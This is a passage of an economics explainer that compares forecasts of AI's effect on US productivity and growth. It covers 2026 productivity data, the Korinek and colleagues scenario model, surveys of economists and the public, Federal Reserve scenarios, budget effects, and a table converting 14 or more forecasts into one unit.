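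The latest figures mostly support this comparison. Output in the third quarter of 2026 grew at a rate of 4.9 percent, as in the 1990s, but over four quarters it grew only 2.6 percent, about its average since 2019. Hours rose 0.2 percent. However, a technology that replaces workers does not have to produce a hiring boom, so the contrast is stronger evidence against a repeat of the 1990s than against AI having any effect.

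The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds more of a resemblance. It uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which one the economy is in. Using data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent chance of a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on utilisation-adjusted TFP.

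Labour productivity had also pulled ahead of TFP around mid-1996. With data only up to 1997, the researchers' model gave only an uncertain signal of a boom that had already begun, so weak TFP in 2026 doesn't rule out a boom. But the signal would probably also be uncertain before a false start, and the researchers have only one computer boom for comparison.

### What each explanation predicts

The competing explanations imply different things about the next few years.

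| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's harvest has begun (Brynjolfsson) | Fast growth continues, and adjusted TFP starts to rise | Adjusted TFP stays near zero for several more years |
| Earlier changes caused the pickup, and AI's gains are still to come (Carollo and colleagues) | Growth rises further as firms learn to use AI | Heavy users of AI still do no better years from now |
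| Firms shed spare workers (CSIS) | Growth falls back as hiring returns to normal | Productivity keeps growing fast while hours grow normally |
| AI construction raised output (GSFM) | Growth slows when data-centre spending levels off | Growth stays high after spending levels off |

More than one of these explanations can be right. Firms could have shed spare workers in 2023, built data centres in 2025 and begun to gain from AI in 2026, and national data would show only steady productivity growth of a little over 2 percent.

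The answer matters for government budgets. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official US budget forecasts, began to assume that AI would raise productivity. CSIS estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the part of the productivity acceleration that came from slower growth in hours worked reversed completely.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish its first estimate of productivity for the fourth quarter of 2026 on 4 February 2027, and will probably revise it a month later. Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 should be more useful, because they will cover the period in which companies began giving whole jobs to AI agents. If productivity in the industries that use AI most still isn't growing faster than it did before, it will be much harder to argue that earlier investment in AI began to raise productivity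 in 2025.

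## How the published scenarios and forecasts compare

Economists who agree on every productivity figure published so far can still expect very different futures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues, helps explain why by running three scenarios through one model and changing only a few inputs. Anthropic, which published the paper through its Anthropic Institute, benefits if people expect AI to matter, but the paper lists every input, and an online version lets readers try their own.

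### What goes into the three scenarios

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each weighted by what employers pay for it. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, the tasks of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, who make up 62 percent of US workers. Five inputs describe what AI does to their work by the start of 2030.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
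|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects (percent of all work) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Adoption (percent of those tasks actually done with AI) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain when a task is done with AI (percent) | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker (percent) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |

(Two more inputs set how easily displaced workers change occupation and how quickly other employers hire them.)

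Multiplying the first two rows shows how much work involves AI in 2030: 4, 12 or 30 percent of the total.

The last row has a historical basis. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that the US economy created about as many new tasks for people as machines took over from 1947 to 1987, and about half as many from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario continues the recent rate, while the extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, unlike in either period.

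Even the extreme scenario assumes that AI only a little more than doubles productivity on each task. This is cautious compared with Anthropic's earlier study of Claude conversations, which found that AI cut the time tasks took by about 80 percent. That would mean a fivefold rise in productivity.

### Why the results are so far apart

The table gives the results for the start of 2030. The "no-AI path" is an economy that keeps growing at 2 percent a year.

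| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (percent above the no-AI path) | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous year (percent) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP (percent above the no-AI path) | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Capital stock (percent above the no-AI path) | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Labour's share of income (percent) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
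| Unemployment (percent) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Even the substantial scenario has the economy growing faster than in 1999, the best year of the computer boom, when GDP grew 4.7 percent.

The TFP row comes from much the same multiplication that Acemoglu used. For the substantial scenario it is:

*0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent*

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the 0.45 is the natural logarithm of a 57 percent gain. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of tasks rises 2.5-fold, adoption threefold and the (logarithmic) gain per task 2.7-fold. Multiplied together, these increases make the TFP gain about 20 times as large. If the extreme scenario kept the modest scenario's adoption rate, its TFP gain would be about 4 percent instead of 13. Someone who expects extremely capable AI but slow adoption would therefore forecast a TFP gain close to the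 substantial scenario's.

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because tasks that move from people to machines require more machines. The share of AI use that replaces workers has almost no effect on TFP but a considerable effect on GDP. Using the modest values in the last two rows of inputs for the extreme scenario would cut its GDP gain nearly in half, assuming displaced workers found new jobs at once.

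The result also depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well for AI. If capital is hard to expand, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario is 21 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent below its no-AI path. If investors will supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the GDP gain is 43 percent, and the average wage is 30 percent above that path.

Under the paper's middle assumption about capital, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital get nearly all the gain. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, could make up that loss.

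### Why the scenarios look alike until 2028

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimate that AI affects 14 percent of work and that people use it for 10 percent of that work. Both shares then follow S-shaped curves to their 2030 values. The table shows the share of all work done with AI, and its middle column is derived from the paper's curves.

| Scenario | Mid-2026 (percent) | Start of 2028 (percent) | Start of 2030 (percent) |
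|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Substantial | 1.4 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Extreme | 1.4 | 7.5 | 30 |

In the extreme scenario, the share rises by 6 percentage points in the first 18 months and by more than 22 in the next two years. The increase accelerates because the two growing shares multiply each other, while the gain on each task also grows. Even so, AI would have raised TFP by only about 2 percent by the start of 2028, and ordinary swings in the data could hide much of that. Two more years of normal productivity figures would therefore be weak evidence against this scenario.

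Adoption would be a better early sign than productivity. But the starting estimate relies on data from late 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues found that business use of ChatGPT was growing very quickly around that time. If the true starting point is higher, the gains should come earlier, but the 2030 results wouldn't change because Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 inputs directly.

### What the model leaves out

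Some omissions make the scenarios too cautious. Besides the missing feedback from AI's discoveries to automation, the model leaves out robots that take over physical work and improvements in machines at tasks they already did before 2024. The last omission is surprising because Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, found with Christopher Tonetti that such improvements may have driven most past TFP growth.

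Other omissions could make the scenarios too optimistic. The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and the further job losses that follow when people who lose their jobs cut their spending. It also assumes that a firm gets the full gain on a task as soon as it starts using AI, so the years of reorganisation that held back factories and computer users can appear only as slow adoption. Korinek and colleagues say they end the scenarios in 2030 largely because they left out robots.

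### Economists who expect strong AI and ordinary growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). It described three levels of AI progress by 2030, including moderate and rapid progress. With moderate progress, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost.

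The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61.4 percent. Yet the median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent in every group. Typical medium-run forecasts from governments and private firms were only half a percentage point lower.

Karger and colleagues also asked people to assume rapid AI progress, and under that assumption the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent, and AI would cause about half of that fall. The richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth. These would be large changes, but the United States has had similar figures before.

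The economists reasoned largely from history. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that, in their view, electrification, the car and the personal computer all took decades to affect national productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade tensions, falling immigration, and limits on energy and data-centre construction.

History is a good reason for caution about 2030, but a weaker one for expecting only 3.5 percent growth in 2050, which would be 20 years after AI had overtaken people at most tasks. If AI followed the personal computer's timetable of 15 to 19 years, the delay would be over by then, so the 2050 forecast needs another justification, such as bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu's objection also applies here, since the computer didn't replace labour in general.

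The survey displayed past economic data prominently, and the researchers suggest that this may have led respondents to keep their forecasts too close to those figures. The survey also included only 69 economists.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. They attribute to Tom Cunningham the contrasting view that disagreement about AI progress matters most. If Karger and colleagues are right, AI's successes since the survey closed in February 2026 may have changed growth forecasts less than one might expect.

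Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each complete set of answers through their model, and the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5 percent.

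The two surveys covered different people at different times, and only 3,259 of the adults in the later one answered every question. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many people don't work out what their beliefs about AI would mean for growth, though they may instead expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

### Scenarios for interest rates and budgets

In November 2026 Kevin Warsh described three scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had begun to study. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that growth is above its long-run average in the first two. In one, workers and investors share the gains and the country stays close to full employment, while in the other, automation raises unemployment. In the third, Rugaber reports, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows.

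Warsh gave no growth rates or probabilities for his cases, which he called "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). They are useful mainly for the third case, which Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce. A crash wouldn't prove that AI was useless, however. US technology shares collapsed in 2000, but productivity kept growing quickly until 2004.

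The Congressional Budget Office has included a productivity gain from AI in its forecasts since February 2026, and this gain raises the tax revenue it expects. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CSIS article, reports that a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, the gain Acemoglu forecasts would reduce deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, and the gain Aghion and Bunel forecast would reduce them by about $3 trillion.

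### Putting the forecasts into one unit

Cunningham lists 14 forecasts, published between March 2023 and September 2025, of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. If each forecast is represented by the middle of its range, the median is about 0.7 points and 12 of the 14 are below 3. The other two, GATE and a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assume that AI eventually does nearly all work.

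Many of the low forecasts share the same inputs, so their agreement is less convincing than it looks. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe uses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and labour savings. The Penn Wharton forecast also uses his adoption figure. Among the higher forecasts, the Bank for International Settlements took its productivity assumption partly from Goldman Sachs.

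The list also mixes units. Acemoglu's 0.07 is TFP growth, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 is growth in output per hour, and the 18 and 30 for the two outliers are total growth, including what would have happened without AI. The table converts everything into extra output growth in three steps:

1. Spread cumulative gains evenly over the forecast period.
2. Multiply TFP gains by 1.5 to allow for extra investment.
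3. Subtract normal growth from total growth. Normal growth is 2 percent for the United States, 3 percent for the world and 1.7 percent for the survey's 2050 forecast.

| Forecast | Period | Original figure | Extra output growth (points a year) | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP 0.66 percent higher | 0.1 | Cheaper existing tasks |
| Penn Wharton | To 2035 | GDP 1.5 percent higher | 0.15 | Cheaper existing tasks |
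| Modest scenario | 2026–2030 | GDP 1.6 percent higher | 0.4 | Light use in cognitive work |
| OECD, for the US | 10 years | TFP growth 0.25–0.6 points higher | 0.4–0.9 | Cheaper tasks, partly offset by slow industries |
| Economists' survey | To 2030 | GDP growth of 2.5 percent | 0.5 | Each economist's own view |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | TFP growth 0.68 points higher | 1.0 | Cheaper existing tasks |
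| Goldman Sachs | 10 years after wide adoption | Growth in output per hour 1.5 points higher | 1.5 | Automation of up to a quarter of work |
| Economists' survey, rapid AI progress | 2050 | GDP growth of 3.5 percent | 1.8 | AI that surpasses people at most tasks |
| Substantial scenario | 2026–2030 | GDP 8.3 percent higher | 2.0 | Wide use in cognitive work |
| Moll and Imas (baseline) | 10–15 years | GDP growth of 4–5 percent | 2–3 | Broad automation, slowed by bottlenecks |
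| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 20 years | Output 18 percent higher, plus 1 point a year | 2.7, then 1.0 | Faster cognitive work and more innovation |
| Extreme scenario | 2026–2030 | GDP 32.4 percent higher | 7.3 | Automation of much cognitive work |
| Korinek and Suh | 20 years to full automation | GDP growth of 18 percent | 16 | AI replaces labour |
| GATE | By 2035 | World growth of 30 percent | 27 | AI replaces labour, and output pays for more AI |
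| Fed, first two scenarios | No date | Growth above average | Above zero | Higher productivity |
| Fed, third scenario | No date | Economic slowdown | Below zero | Disappointing returns on investment |
| Congressional Budget Office | 10-year budget | Higher output per hour | Above zero | Gradual gains from AI |

(The survey figures are the least comparable, because the forecasts subtracted from them may already include some gains from AI. The 1.5 multiplier is also only a convention. In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP.)

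Much of the disagreement is about speed. Aghion and Bunel forecast output about 10 percent higher after ten years, while in the substantial scenario it is 8.3 percent higher after about four. Even the modest scenario, the most cautious of the three, has about the same TFP gain by 2030 as Acemoglu forecasts for a whole decade.

An average can also hide whether the rate is rising or falling. The extreme scenario adds an average of 7.3 points a year but more than 13 in its final year, while the boost in the Penn Wharton forecast peaks in 2032 and then fades. Goldman Sachs's ten-year forecast has no fixed starting date because the ten years begin only once firms have widely adopted AI.

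The forecasts above 10 points depend on AI replacing nearly all labour, and the forecasters themselves don't necessarily expect that soon. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that the model produces 30 percent growth with some reasonable inputs, but that he doesn't expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years.
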